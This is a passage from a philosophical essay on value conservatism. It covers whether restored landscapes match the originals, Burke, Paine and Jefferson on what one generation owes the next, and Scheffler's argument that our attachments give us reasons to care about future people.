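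The size of the effect is also a problem for conservatives. If owning a mug for a few minutes can more than double the price people put on it, bias alone might make them reject a statue that is 1% better or a college that is 10% better. We then can't use their reluctance to measure how strong the reason to keep the old one is, or treat it as enough to show that there is a reason. Conservatives have better evidence when people gladly replace ordinary things but hesitate to replace a fine one that they neither own nor expect to see.

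## Is a restored natural place as valuable as the original?

Many people want to save forests and rivers that they neither own nor expect to visit, so wild places make a good test of value conservatism. Replacement became a practical question when Australians argued over mining the sands of Fraser Island. The deputy prime minister suggested that mining could resume once the public knew more about how companies restored the land afterwards. An official inquiry held that mining would permanently destroy the impression of a wild island, even if companies could bring back all the plants.

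In *Faking Nature*, Elliot (1982) discusses a similar case, in which a company wants to mine coastal dunes for rutile, a titanium ore. Everyone agrees that the dunes are good for their own sake. The company promises to rebuild them afterwards and says that any loss of value will be temporary. Elliot uses the name "the restoration thesis" for the claim that creating something of equal value later makes up for destroying something valuable now.

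People might object to the rebuilt dunes if the company did the work badly, with the wrong plants and few of the birds. They might also object to a perfect copy, because wind and sea did not make it. Only the second objection can support value conservatism, since a maximiser would also object to a bad copy.

### How good are the copies?

Elliot thought that real restoration projects were notoriously ineffective, and that this was the environmentalists' strongest argument because it appeals to people of very different moral outlooks. Later evidence mostly supports his view that restorations fall short. *Structural and Functional Loss in Restored Wetland Ecosystems* (Moreno-Mateos, Power and colleagues, 2012) combined data from 621 wetlands. Even a century after restoration, measures of biological structure (mainly plant life) averaged 26% lower than in comparable undamaged wetlands, and measures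 of how the wetlands functioned (mainly carbon stored in the soil) averaged 23% lower.

In *Anthropogenic ecosystem disturbance and the recovery debt*, Moreno-Mateos, Barbier and colleagues (2017) looked at 3,035 plots in many kinds of ecosystem. While recovering, the plots had roughly half as many organisms as undamaged ones and about 30% less species diversity.

Governments nevertheless rely on something like the restoration thesis when they allow biodiversity offsets, in which a developer destroys a habitat in exchange for creating, restoring or protecting one elsewhere. Since 2024, most new developments in England have had to leave habitats at least 10% better than before, as measured on an official scale. This resembles the sculptor's offer to the town. However, *The ecological outcomes of biodiversity offsets under "no net loss" policies* (zu Ermgassen et al., 2019), a global review,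 found that only about a third of the policies and projects reported avoiding a net loss, and most of those successes involved wetlands.

A maximiser can respond to such figures by requiring more restoration. If a restored wetland were worth 74% of an untouched one, restoring about 1.35 hectares for every hectare destroyed would make up the difference. That ratio is only an illustration, because a biological index doesn't measure value. But a developer who restores enough land, or restores it well enough, can answer the objection that copies are poor, while a value conservative should still see some reason to leave the old wetland alone.

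### The forged Vermeer

Elliot isolates the other loss by imagining a restoration so successful that close inspection would not reveal that anyone had ever mined the dunes. An engineer might then argue that two landscapes that are exactly alike must be equally valuable. Elliot replies that the engineer is assuming what he needs to prove, namely that nothing outside a landscape, such as how it came about, can affect its value.

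He supports the reply with examples from art:

- The council wants to lay sewage pipes under a sculpture in your garden that is too fragile to move. It offers an exact replica, which you would be unlikely to accept as full compensation.
- You receive a Vermeer for your birthday and then learn that it is a perfect copy of one that no longer exists. You are disappointed, though the picture looks the same as it did a minute ago.
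- You treasure a delicate carving until you discover that its maker used the bone of someone killed for the purpose.

The third example shows that origin can matter even without deception, since the carving is not a fake. If history can give a thing final value, as it seems to for Lincoln's pen, a forest's natural origin may do the same. Elliot uses "natural" to mean roughly "unmodified by human activity", which is a matter of degree. He does not think that everything natural is good, since diseases are natural. He also denies that putting a boundary round a wilderness turns it into an artefact, because preventing damage, unlike repairing it, leaves the place continuous with its past.

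We care whether Vermeer painted a picture partly because we judge it as the work of someone with certain intentions and skills, but a forest has no author. Elliot accepts this difference but argues that our response to a forest still involves judgement as well as feeling. He had long admired a stand of mountain ash for its straight trees of uniform height. When he learned that people had planted it to replace a forest that had burned down, he saw the trees differently and valued them less.

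The story is less helpful than it looks, because an expert would have known from the trees' uniformity that people had planted them. Elliot may have been reacting partly to an inferior copy. In his better example, someone secretly replaces your Vermeer with a perfect replica. He says you have lost something valuable even if you never find out. Many people would agree, and the same reasoning applies to a hiker who believes that a rebuilt forest is untouched.

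This may be a good argument against the restoration thesis, but it is not yet an argument for Cohen's view. Elliot says he values the forest because it is a specific kind of forest, with a certain sort of history. Suppose lightning burns down an ancient forest and another grows in its place without human help. The new forest is just as natural as the old one, so its origin gives us nothing to regret. Cohen would say we still have reason to regret losing the particular forest that burned. Someone who cares only about naturalness can also be a maximiser who ranks wild forests above planted ones.

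### Katz's "big lie"

The American philosopher Eric Katz went further than Elliot in a 1992 article called "The Big Lie". In his view, restored nature is not nature at all. Katz (2015), in *Ecological Restoration and Domination*, restates the argument and answers two decades of critics. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Artefacts exist because people designed them for some human purpose, whereas natural things have no designer.
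2. Much of the value of natural things lies in their freedom from human control.
3. People design every restoration project and carry it out for some human purpose.
4. So a restored place is an artefact, or at best a mixture of natural things and artefacts, and it can't have the value of the original.

Katz also regards restoration as a form of domination, because it treats nature as something that people may take apart and reassemble as they like. He thinks that if governments come to believe engineers can always restore a landscape, "protection" will stop meaning anything. He doesn't oppose every project. He thinks rebuilding the dunes near his community on Fire Island, New York, might be justified for people's benefit, but he would not call it restoring nature.

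The third step is open to objection when people restore a place for the sake of other species. The philosopher Yeuk-Sze Lo gives the example of planting bamboo for pandas. Katz answers that people really plant it because they like looking at pandas. That may be true of some donors, but it is a poor reply in general because it assumes that no one could act for an animal's sake.

Lo also considers Mary, who has a pacemaker but whom nobody thinks of as an artefact. Katz accepts that she is partly one, and more so than Sally, whose heart works unaided. But if that is right, being partly an artefact does not make Mary any less valuable, so we need a further reason to think that it makes a forest less valuable. Katz replies that human beings and nature are different, and that freedom from human control is a large part of what makes nature in particular valuable. This position is coherent, but it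 makes the argument depend almost entirely on its second step.

Steven Vogel (2003), in *The Nature of Artifacts*, challenges the distinction between nature and artefacts. He asks why the products of one evolved species should count as outside nature, and points out that every artefact has features its maker never intended. According to Katz, Vogel also argues that if "natural" means untouched by people, almost nothing natural is left. Vogel compares restoration to having a child, which parents do intentionally to create someone who will lead a life of their own. Katz replies that restorers usually want a particular result, such as the oak savanna that European settlers found in the American Midwest, and so resemble parents who have already decided that their baby will be a concert pianist.

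Katz accepts that naturalness comes in degrees. A fence that catches blowing sand makes a more natural dune than a bulldozer does. This lets him answer Vogel's claim that the distinction is useless, because places can be more or less natural even if few are entirely so. But it also makes calling restoration a "big lie" look like an exaggeration. If volunteers only pull up some imported weeds and the native plants then spread by themselves, the place may be nearly as natural as it was before the weeds arrived.

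The Australian philosopher Richard Sylvan thought that nature could eventually erase all human influence. If people abandon a garden in a forest clearing, the forest will grow back over it. Katz replies that the new growth will always differ from what would have grown there if nobody had made the garden. It will, but a forest hit by a storm also differs from what would have grown without the storm, and we don't think less of it for that. Katz needs to show that a difference matters more when people caused it, even a thousand years after they left.

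### Repairing a picture

Forgery may also be the wrong comparison. Light (2009), in *Contrefaire l'art ou contrefaire la nature*, distinguishes malicious restoration, which people offer as an excuse for doing damage, from benevolent restoration, which remedies damage already done. Elliot's mining company is engaged in malicious restoration. Benevolent restoration seems more like repairing a picture than forging one.

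Light imagines a great painting on three panels. The middle panel is damaged when the lorry carrying it crashes, and a skilled restorer repairs it. The panel still belongs to a larger work whose value survives, so we would not say that the gallery now owns two-thirds of a masterpiece and one-third of a fake. Similarly, a restored patch of forest might link two untouched ones and let animals move between them.

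But some repairs replace more than others. Light draws on the philosopher Mark Sagoff, who wrote about Michelangelo's *Pietà* after a man attacked it with a hammer in 1972. Sagoff distinguishes purist restoration, which reattaches the original fragments, from integral restoration, which adds new parts. The Vatican made new parts from a cast where it had to, and Sagoff thought that the result was no longer simply Michelangelo's work. Light agrees, and concedes that most ecological restoration seems to be integral. Cleaning up rubbish or removing invasive plants is closer to purist restoration.

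For a value conservative, this is the most useful distinction in the debate. Clearing rubbish out of a stream conserves it, because the same stream remains. Elliot mentions an American project in which engineers moved two kilometres of a creek to make room for a road and gave the new channel boulders, bends and log shelters for fish. That looks much more like replacing the creek. Drawing a line between these cases is as hard as it was with All Souls.

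Light also asks why, if a restored forest is only a fake, we shouldn't tear it down and restore it again. Elliot's early view gives no clear answer, but on Cohen's view we have a reason to keep the forest because it now exists and is valuable. The restoration problem then returns, since the same reason would count against clearing a fine planted forest to bring back the marsh that was there before.

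Elliot later moderated his position. As Light reports, his 1997 book, also called *Faking Nature*, says more about the good that some restorations do, and he distanced himself from Katz. He allowed that a restored place can regain natural value over time, though never the value that people destroyed. He also came to describe natural origin as having no value by itself but multiplying or intensifying a place's other values.

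Suppose the dunes' beauty and variety of life are worth 80, and their natural origin multiplies this by 1.25, for a total of 100. A perfect copy would be worth only 80, so the company would not have made up for the loss. But barren ground is worth nothing, however natural, so planting a wood there is pure gain. And if the company rebuilt the dunes with so much more life that they were worth 101, the multiplier would give a maximiser no reason to refuse the mine.

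That last version is the proper test of value conservatism, but the literature on restoration seldom discusses it. Elliot and Katz mostly argue that the copy is worth less. If someone would still hesitate to replace the original with a copy worth 101, even after that figure has been lowered to reflect the copy's different history, they have a conservative reason that neither Elliot nor Katz has supplied.

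### Volunteers in Chicago

Light (2006), in *Ethics and Ecological Restoration*, argues that volunteers who restore land also restore a relationship between people and the place where they live, even if Katz is right that the restored land is an artefact. At its height, a group of projects around Chicago attracted 2,500 to 3,000 volunteers a year to help restore 17,000 acres of oak savanna. In a survey of 306 of them, the greatest sources of satisfaction were a sense of doing something meaningful and fascination with nature. People who have learned how hard it is to repair a savanna may also be less willing to let someone build on it.

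The survey is good evidence that volunteers find the work rewarding, but they chose to do it, so the survey is weaker evidence of what the work would do for everyone else. Katz quotes a more basic objection from the philosopher Ned Hettinger, that this relationship depends on people having first done harm. It would be strange to recommend a cycle of damage and repair as the ideal way to live with nature. But Light can value the repair without recommending the damage, just as a couple can be closer after repairing a quarrel they had no reason to start.

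Others have tried to describe restoration that does not amount to control. King (2019), in *On the Ethical Significance of Ecological Restoration*, regards restoration as collaboration with other species. Ladkin asks restorers to work as co-creators with nature, aim for healthier and more diverse land, learn from the land, and take account of its own "projects". These conditions answer Katz's charge of domination better than his charge about value, because a considerate restorer can still produce a place with the wrong history.

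The volunteers' bond with the savanna gives them a reason to keep it now, much as Quigley's account of attachment would predict. But that bond would not have given anyone a reason to keep the original before it disappeared, and a mining company could offer the same benefit by inviting local people to help replant its dunes.

### Being hard to replace

Some defenders of wild places would say no copy will do because the original is irreplaceable. Matthes (2013), in *Engaging with the Past*, argues that this explains much less than it seems to. Everything has a unique history, even each umbrella in a shop, so a unique history can't by itself make a thing irreplaceable in any way that matters. Matthes therefore calls a thing irreplaceable only if every plausible substitute would fail to be valuable in the same way.

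On this definition, being irreplaceable does not give a thing the special value we find in relics and heirlooms. If only one umbrella were left and nobody could make another, it would be irreplaceable, but we would still value it only for keeping off the rain. Things can also have that special value without being irreplaceable. A fan might be equally happy with any of the guitars that Jimi Hendrix played, but would still value the one they got for its history.

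Matthes uses this to criticise Cohen, who held that the bearers of value matter as well as the value they bear. On that view, every beautiful flower in a field is irreplaceable because it is a separate flower with its own beauty. But if a child steals the bunch you have just picked, you can pick another and have nothing to regret. Matthes also finds it arbitrary that Cohen treats bearers of intrinsic value as irreplaceable but not useful things, which are just as distinct from one another. Cohen could reply that he claimed only a weak reason to preserve existing bearers of value, which would barely matter for a common flower. Although such a weak reason is hard to disprove, it is unclear why we should believe it exists.

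Matthes argues that old things are special because they connect us with the past. The desk at which Jefferson drafted the Declaration of Independence, for example, links us to the eighteenth century, which we cannot visit. On this view, a perfect copy of the dunes lacks the originals' connection with the past because it did not exist when the sea formed them. But if ten stretches of dune share the same significant history, losing one may weaken our connection with that history only a little. Matthes also holds that reasons to preserve a thing depend on reasons to engage with it, so we would have no reason to preserve even the *Mona Lisa* if nobody could ever see it again. Elliot, who valued wild rivers partly because they exist independently of us, would probably still see reason to preserve a river that no one could reach.

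Both kinds of loss are at issue when scientists claim to have revived an extinct animal. In April 2025 the American company Colossal Biosciences announced the birth of three dire wolves, a species that died out more than 10,000 years ago. Its scientists had made 20 edits to 14 genes in grey-wolf cells and left the rest of the genome unchanged. The pups are therefore very imperfect copies, and many biologists said they were simply modified grey wolves.

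Katz imagined a series of ways to return grey wolves to a region, from wolves that wander in from Canada, through wolves bred in captivity, to clones. He thought the resulting populations would differ in value even if they all thrived. If a future laboratory reproduced the whole dire-wolf genome, a dire wolf made from it would belong with the clones. It would also lack the unbroken line of descent that connects a living wolf with its ancestors.

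Nobody has to give up an existing dire wolf to get a new one, so a value conservative can welcome the new animals and still regret the loss of the old ones. Conservatism would become relevant if someone proposed letting today's grey wolves die out because a laboratory could later make better ones.

### Place as the given

All these writers treat the forest or the dune as separate from the people who value it, an assumption that Switzer (2023) rejects in *Placed*. Cohen thought that some things should be taken as given, and Switzer argues that place is the "given" he was trying to identify. By a place she means a living community of people, other creatures, land and water, with a memory shared across generations. In her view, our capacity to value things comes from place, so we can't judge its worth from outside or treat it as one value among others.

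Switzer develops this idea from the experience of peoples uprooted by colonisers, and from feminist and Indigenous writers who describe resistance to that uprooting. She contrasts belonging to a place with the outlook of a tourist in Antigua, who enjoys the sunshine and never has to think about what constant drought means for the people who live there. She thinks Cohen saw how capitalism wears down people's ability to value what exists, by getting them used to one small transgression after another.

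If she is right, even a perfect copy of a landscape could leave out most of what mattered. Ecologists might rebuild a river valley exactly, but the place would not be restored if the people who fished there and named its pools were still living in a distant city. Their return to a damaged valley might restore more of the place than an exact rebuilding without them.

This adds to Cohen's account, in which most examples were things one can picture without people. Cohen's bias favours existing things, which after two centuries may include the settlers' orchards and stone farmhouses. But Switzer counts both living in a place and seeking a lost one among the things to take as given, so her view can support people who want to undo the present arrangement. Cohen might agree with them on grounds of justice, which he put first, though his conservatism alone would give the orchards some protection.

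Her view is harder to apply where two peoples have roots in the same valley. The settlers' descendants may have tended those orchards for eight generations and know no other home. If place is not one value among others, we can't settle the matter by weighing one people's attachment against the other's, and we can't determine from Switzer's account of belonging to a place alone whose belonging should give way.

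## What did Burke and later conservatives say one generation owes the next?

Two peoples with roots in the same valley may each feel that they owe something to their ancestors and grandchildren. Cohen's argument does not depend on such obligations, but they are central to an older conservative tradition that most historians trace to Edmund Burke, an Irish-born member of the British Parliament. In *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), Burke described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and the unborn.

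Burke was answering a sermon by the minister Richard Price about the Revolution of 1688, in which Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary. Price had said that the revolution gave the English a right to choose their governors, dismiss them for misconduct and frame a government for themselves. Burke replied that the English had inherited their liberties and had never claimed a right to start afresh.

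### An estate held for life

Burke modelled this inheritance on the entail, a legal arrangement that kept land in one family. The holder could live on the income but could not sell the estate or leave it to an outsider. Burke thought the living were likewise "temporary possessors and life-renters" of their society. He said they must not commit waste, a legal term for the damage a temporary holder does to a property. He warned that a generation that pulls down what it inherited leaves its successors a ruin and teaches them to treat its own work with as little respect.

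Burke included so many generations because he thought that the state exists for the sake of science, art and virtue, which no single generation can complete. A partnership to trade in pepper or coffee, by contrast, serves a passing interest, so the merchants can dissolve it whenever they like. Burke also thought that people need some continuity to plan their lives, and that without it they would be "little better than the flies of a summer". He imagined a teacher who finishes training a pupil, only to find that society has changed so much that the training is worthless.

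Burke accepted some change because he held that a state "without the means of some change" cannot conserve itself. He saw the events of 1688 as an example of correcting only the part that had failed. Parliament departed from the strict line of succession in an emergency, but it chose close relatives of the old king and kept the crown hereditary.

Burke also wanted reform to be slow, so that people could see the effect of each step before taking the next. The speed of a change therefore matters for him, which Pugh and colleagues denied. So he would have less trouble than Cohen with a college that replaces one custom a year. If the fellows check each reform and it works, they have done what Burke asked, even if none of the original customs survives.

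### The earth belongs to the living

Burke's book drew many replies, as Canavan (1999) recounts in *Burke and the French Revolution I*. The most famous came from Thomas Paine, the English-born radical who had supported the American Revolution. Burke had quoted a declaration in which Parliament submitted itself, its heirs and its posterity to William and Mary for ever. In *The Rights of Man*, Paine accepted that Parliament could settle the crown for the people it represented, but denied that it could bind anyone later. He argued that one generation does not own the next, and that English law did not let even a parent control a child past the age of 21. Old laws stay in force, he said, only because the living could repeal them and have not, which he counted as consent.

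Burke and Paine were partly arguing about different things. Burke distinguished what Parliament has the power to do from what it is morally entitled to do, and he was mainly concerned with the second. Paine wrote that a whole nation has a right to do whatever it chooses. That is hard to accept as it stands, since a nation might choose to persecute some of its members. But he exposed a weakness in Burke's example, because the Parliament that had just altered the succession was telling all later ones that they could never choose a king.

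Someone who agrees with Paine can still be a value conservative. If the town has reason to keep its bronze statue because the statue is good, that reason does not depend on the dead sculptor having any authority over the town.

Thomas Jefferson had reached a similar conclusion a year before Burke's book appeared. Jefferson, in *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* (September 1789), wrote that the earth belongs "in usufruct" to the living. A usufruct is a right to use a property and take its fruits without using up the property itself. The historian Herbert Sloan points out that the general idea was a cliché by then (Sloan (1993), in *The Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living*, traces it back to seventeenth-century writers on natural law). But Jefferson also tried to calculate how long one generation's decisions could bind a country:

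1. He first imagined a generation whose members are all born on one day, come of age at 21 and die at 55. At 21 they could bind themselves for 34 years, and at 54 for only one.
2. In reality, people come of age and die every day. So he took a table by the French naturalist Buffon, which gave the ages at which 23,994 people had died, and supposed a society with 23,994 births a year and the same pattern of deaths.
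3. Such a society would always have 617,703 members, of whom 348,417 would be over 21. Each year 10,675 people would turn 21.
4. Half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead 18 years and 8 months later, which he rounded to 19 years.
5. After that, most of the people who could have agreed to a law or a debt are dead. He concluded that every law, constitution and public debt should expire after 19 years.

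Because the population is constant, a new adult replaces each one who dies. So 19 years is also roughly when people who had no say in the law begin to outnumber those who did. The figure depends on how long people live. If everyone lived to exactly 80, half of the original adults would be dead after 29.5 years.

The calculation is more exact than the principle behind it. A person who turns 21 the day after a law passes must wait almost 19 years to have a say on it. A law can also lose its original majority much sooner than that. If 60% of adults vote for it, the survivors among them will make up only half of all adults once a sixth of those voters have died.

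Jefferson's clearest example was about debt. He imagined that earlier kings of France had borrowed so much from Genoa that the interest equalled the entire net income from French land. He thought it absurd that the living should have to hand their country over to the Genoese. He drew the same conclusion about land given in perpetuity to churches, hospitals and colleges. On his view, All Souls could keep its endowment only as long as the living allowed it.

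Jefferson rejected the view, which Paine would later defend, that people consent to a law by not repealing it. He argued that a majority may want to repeal a law and fail because of factions, bribery or unequal representation. If laws expire, their supporters have to act to renew them. Experiments on status quo bias further support this argument, since people who favour whatever arrangement they already have may leave a law alone without endorsing it.

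James Madison, who later followed Jefferson as president, replied in February 1790. In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, he argued that nature may have given the earth to the living, but only in its natural state. The dead improved it, and those who enjoy the improvements take on obligations with them. He added that a debt may pay for something that benefits later people as well as the living, such as repelling a conquest. It may even mainly benefit later people, as he thought was perhaps true of the United States' debt at the time. He proposed that one generation should not charge the next more than it provides. By this rule, a generation could leave its successors a debt of 60 for building a harbour worth 100 to them, but not a debt of 120.

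Madison also thought that a constitution that kept lapsing would never gain the reverence that age brings, and that nobody could be sure of their property as the expiry date approached. His deepest objection was that Jefferson relied on majority rule, which also binds people who never agreed to it. If silence cannot count as consent, each new adult would have to accept majority rule explicitly before any vote could bind them. This objection seems right. Jefferson still has a practical case for letting laws expire, but he has not proved that they must.

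### When we know the replacement is better

Much of Burke's case against sweeping change concerns how little reformers know. He thought that each person's "private stock of reason" is small, and that we do better to draw on what nations have learned over centuries. Old customs may contain wisdom that nobody can put into words. Reformers also compare an existing institution, whose faults people know, with an imagined one, whose faults nobody has yet been able to discover. These are good reasons for caution, but they no longer apply if we know that the replacement is better.

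His argument about continuity still applies, since constant change could ruin people's plans even if each new arrangement were an improvement. A maximiser can count that harm, but can't so easily accommodate Burke's claim that the living are not full owners. A tenant who pulls down a house to build a better one still exceeds their rights, but wrongs the landlord rather than the house. If the town has a similar reason to keep its statue, it owes this to other people, whereas Cohen thought the statue itself deserved to be cherished.

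The philosophers Geoffrey Brennan and Alan Hamlin have tried to separate these ideas. As O’Hara (2014) explains in *Conservatism, Epistemology, Risk and Mind*, they describe three ways in which conservatives can differ from other people:

- Practical conservatives have different beliefs about the facts. They may expect a reform to fail, for example.
- Postural conservatives share other people's values but take a different attitude to them, such as greater caution about risk.
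- Substantive conservatives recognise a value that others do not, such as value in the present state of things simply because it is the present one.

A person can fit any combination of these descriptions. Burke's doubts about reformers fit the first two. Cohen was a substantive conservative if, as Bader read him, he thought that a thing's existence adds to its value. Otherwise he was closer to a postural conservative, though his attitude had nothing to do with risk.

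Caution, as Brennan and Hamlin explain it, is far from Cohen's view. They suggest that people committed to an ideal rate a society much lower as soon as it falls short of that ideal, while conservatives lower their rating more gradually. Suppose two people agree that an ideal society would be worth 100, but one rates the present society at 30 and the other at 85. If a revolution has an even chance of achieving the ideal or ending in a collapse worth nothing, its expected value is 50, so the first person should support it and the second should oppose it. If the ideal were certain to follow, both should support it.

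The political theorist Martin Beckstein proposed a test, asking whether people who resist change under uncertainty would still resist it once the uncertainty had gone. If not, he thought, they are only averse to risk, and true conservatives must value the status quo itself. In *Conservatism, Epistemology and Value*, O'Hara (2016) defends such caution as genuine conservatism. His first principle is that societies are so complex that our data and theories about them are highly uncertain. His second is that people tend to undervalue what they have, so the burden of proof should fall on the innovator, and change should be gradual and, where possible, reversible.

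O'Hara replies that Beckstein's test can never take place, because uncertainty about society never goes away. His own test is a country as badly off as Syria was in 2016, where a sceptical conservative might welcome radical change because there is much less to lose. His reply is a good defence of caution in politics, but it doesn't extend to smaller things. Beckstein's test is possible for a statue, because a town can inspect a finished cast. Someone who passes it has a reason that O'Hara's two principles don't provide.

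O'Hara also questions a bias towards the status quo by asking which period counts as the present. His example is the Saturnalia, a Roman festival at which masters served their slaves. Presumably a Roman conservative did not want to keep things as they were that week. O'Hara raises this objection against Cohen, but it is a bigger problem for anyone who values the status quo as a whole. Cohen's bias favoured particular valuable things, which can include both the festival and the ordinary customs it interrupted.

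### Oakeshott's attachment to the present

The English philosopher Michael Oakeshott came closer to Cohen. His essay "On Being Conservative" began as a lecture in Swansea in 1956, according to Liberty Fund's *On Being a Conservative Philosopher*, and it treats conservatism as a disposition to enjoy what we have. *Michael Oakeshott on being a conservative* reproduces a passage in which he says that conservatives value the present because it is familiar, not because it is old or because they think it better than any alternative. They want to tell it, "Stay with me because I am attached to you."

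A person with this attitude can admit that the new statue is better and still want to keep the old one. Oakeshott thought reform was risky, but *Oakeshott On Conservatism, Cont'd* (Pollack 2009) also quotes him as saying that innovation always brings some loss, while the gain is only possible. Even a successful reform removes something familiar, so the loss is certain and this part of his argument does not depend on ignorance.

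However, Oakeshott's reason resembles Cohen's personal valuing more than his particular valuing. People who know the statue have this reason, but a tourist may not. Oakeshott also did not think the conservative disposition suits everyone. Gauthier's *Oakeshott on Being a Conservative* quotes his remark that it suits a person with something to lose "which he has learned to care for". A family with no land and little food might reasonably prefer the unknown.

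The disposition also gives less guidance about successors than Burke's partnership does. If what matters is enjoying what is present, the townspeople have reason to keep the statue while they live with it, but this alone gives them no reason to leave it to their grandchildren. Since nobody is born familiar with the statue, the grandchildren will have their own reason to keep it only if they grow up with it.

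### Trustees for the unborn

The English philosopher Roger Scruton returned the focus to later generations. In an article for *The Times*, he interpreted Burke's partnership as a form of trusteeship, in which we conserve the benefits we inherit and pass them on (Scruton 2006). He thought this should appeal to environmentalists. In another passage, which Deneen (2007) quotes, he said that political agreements among the living let them push costs on to unborn people, who cannot complain. He concluded that reviving trusteeship was the only hope.

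But trustees can have different duties. Trustees of a pension fund should sell an investment when a better one comes along, because they hold a certain amount of value for the members, while trustees of a family's portraits may have to keep those particular portraits. Burke's entail resembles the second kind of trust, since it protects a particular estate, but Scruton's talk of benefits could fit either kind.

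The difference matters for the town because its unborn residents are not yet attached to either statue. A trustee of the first kind, whose duty is to do what is best for them, should have the new statue made if it would serve them slightly better, even allowing for the old one's history. So concern for the unborn can count against keeping a particular thing. To reach Cohen's conclusion, Scruton would need to argue that we hold the statue itself in trust.

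Times Higher Education's *Green Philosophy*, a review of Scruton's book of that name, raises doubts about our partnership with both the dead and the unborn. If we cannot harm the dead, it is unclear why we should respect their efforts instead of making the best use of them. We also partly determine how many future people there will be and who they are, so we help choose the partners we are supposed to answer to. The Land's *Green Conservatism* adds that Scruton's philosophy conserves existing inequalities and power structures. Burke openly accepted this, defending hereditary rank and bishops with £10,000 a year. Cohen thought that injustice has no value to conserve, so he could not have agreed with Burke.

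A partnership between generations should also limit what the living hand down. Jefferson and Madison both wanted to limit the debt passed on, though they set the limit differently. Jefferson's idea of usufruct also makes the living temporary holders, much as Burke's entail does. Burke is less consistent. He praised the English for holding on to their political gains "as in a kind of mortmain for ever". Mortmain, literally "dead hand", is the permanent ownership of land by a body such as the church. Yet he also argued that when a decision affects many generations, they should have some share in making it.

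Burke used this second idea to defend slow reform, which lets later people judge and correct each step. But the idea counts equally against making anything impossible to change. If the town keeps the statue and leaves its grandchildren free to melt it, they have some share in the decision. They lose that share if the town finds a way to forbid melting it for ever, even if the town was right to value the statue. Burke could reply that some restrictions, such as secure property, are a benefit, and that successors would be worse off if everything were always open to revision. That would justify making certain changes difficult, but not ruling them out for ever.

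Successors who are free to choose may still not be very independent. The town's children learn what to admire from the adults around them. If those adults teach them to revere the old statue, the children will probably vote to keep it, and Paine would have to count their vote as consent.

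## Does attachment to what exists give a reason to care about future people?

Burke and Scruton appealed to what the living owe the unborn. In *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, Scheffler (2018) argues that some of our strongest reasons to care about future people come instead from our attachment to things that exist now.

Value conservatism favours existing things, but it can still give a reason to care about people who don't exist yet, because many of the things Scheffler has in mind are practices, not objects. Unlike a statue, which can outlast everyone who knew it, a choir lasts only if new singers replace those who die. Anyone who wants the choir to continue for centuries must therefore want more people to be born.

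Many philosophers who write about the future start from welfare and count each person's equally, no matter when that person lives. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, cite Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate that at least 10¹⁶ people could still live. By that estimate, lowering the risk of extinction by one in ten million would be worth a billion lives on average. Scheffler accepts that we may have moral reasons of this kind. But philosophers have not agreed on how to rank possible populations, and he doubts that even an agreed ranking would explain why we care about our successors.

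### A world without successors

Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, asks readers to imagine they will live a normal lifespan, but an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after they die. Most people would say this mattered to them. A cancer researcher might well lose heart, because a cure could be decades away. Yet researchers work happily towards cures they don't expect to live to see. Their work seems to depend more on other people's survival than on their own.

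Much of our horror at the asteroid is for our families and friends. Scheffler sets this concern aside by turning to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humanity has been infertile for over 25 years. Everyone alive can still have a normal lifespan, but nobody will come after them. James imagined people sinking into apathy and losing interest even in sex, and Scheffler finds this broadly plausible. He predicts that people would lose confidence in the value of many activities, and calls this the "afterlife conjecture", where "afterlife" means the lives of others after our own deaths.

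People might despair only because they had expected humanity to continue, or because they feared growing old with nobody to look after them. Scheffler admits that he is guessing, but he replies that a generation that had always known it was the last would probably lack confidence from the start, and that robot carers would not make the situation acceptable.

He also imagines a drug that would make people in the infertile world falsely believe that others will come after them. The drug might restore their enthusiasm, but Scheffler thinks few of us would regard it as a real solution. If so, we believe that the value of what we do depends on people actually coming after us. That belief could be mistaken. Scheffler thinks it is right about cancer research but is less sure about a historian's work on Bulgarian military history. Without successors, pain relief would matter as much as ever, and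 he expects friendship would still matter a great deal.

### Four kinds of reason

In their review *Samuel Scheffler, Why Worry About Future Generations?*, Meijers and Wolters (2020) explain the four kinds of reason that Scheffler draws from this dependence:

- **Interest.** Our own lives go better if our activities are worthwhile, and many of them are worthwhile only if people will be there to benefit. An engineer who makes bridges safer in earthquakes needs there to be people to cross them.
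- **Love.** Many of us love humanity itself. We would grieve at its end even if none of our projects were at stake, much as we would grieve for a person.
- **Valuation.** If we value singing, friendship or scholarship, we want it to continue, and it can't continue without people.
- **Reciprocity.** Later people depend on us to leave them a habitable planet, and we depend on them to give much of our work a point. A forester who plants oaks is in this position with whoever will use the timber.

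Meijers and Wolters suggest that love may be the basic reason, since we would hardly devote our lives to projects that outlast us if we didn't already care about the people who will benefit. They find reciprocity harder to understand as a reason, because we usually reciprocate when someone has done something for us, but future people need only exist for our work to have a point.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves objected in a 2019 review that Scheffler mostly describes what we care about. Learning that we love humanity doesn't help much to explain why we should worry about future generations, because we can then ask why we should love humanity. She considers two other readings. His reasons might be self-interested, but it would be grotesque to protect billions of people mainly so that our own work feels worthwhile, and Scheffler rejects this reading. Or they might be moral, but then they seem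 to rest on the fact that future people matter, which is the starting point of the welfare view.

The best reply is that attachment gives us a reason only when its object is worth valuing. Meijers and Wolters read Scheffler this way. A slaveholder's attachment to plantation life gives no reason to preserve it, so Scheffler is doing more than describing attachments. His reasons also go beyond concern for welfare. A singer would have a reason to hope that our successors sing even if some other pastime would make them just as happy.

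This reply shows that reasons of Scheffler's kind can exist, but not that they are strong. Meijers and Wolters compare them with non-moral reasons to end global poverty. People in rich countries may have such reasons, but they are trivial compared with how bad and wrong poverty is. In *Meaning and Value Across the Generations*, Scheffler (2021) suggests that his reasons can work alongside moral ones and give people more motivation to act. Meijers and Wolters add that the reasons might support a duty of justice to the living. If justice protects people's ability to lead worthwhile lives, and that ability depends on having successors, we may owe it to one another to make sure that humanity survives.

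Cholbi (2015), in *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality*, doubts that we can learn anything about conservatism from our reactions to extinction. Someone who cares only about how much good experience the world contains can also hope that humanity survives, because more people could then have good lives. Cholbi also points out that we can value a thing without wanting to preserve it, as when we value childhood but don't want to remain children. Scheffler and a maximiser would both regret the infertile world, so we can't use it to decide between their views. For that, we need to compare two futures with equal welfare that differ in what continues.

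### Do people value humanity's survival in this way?

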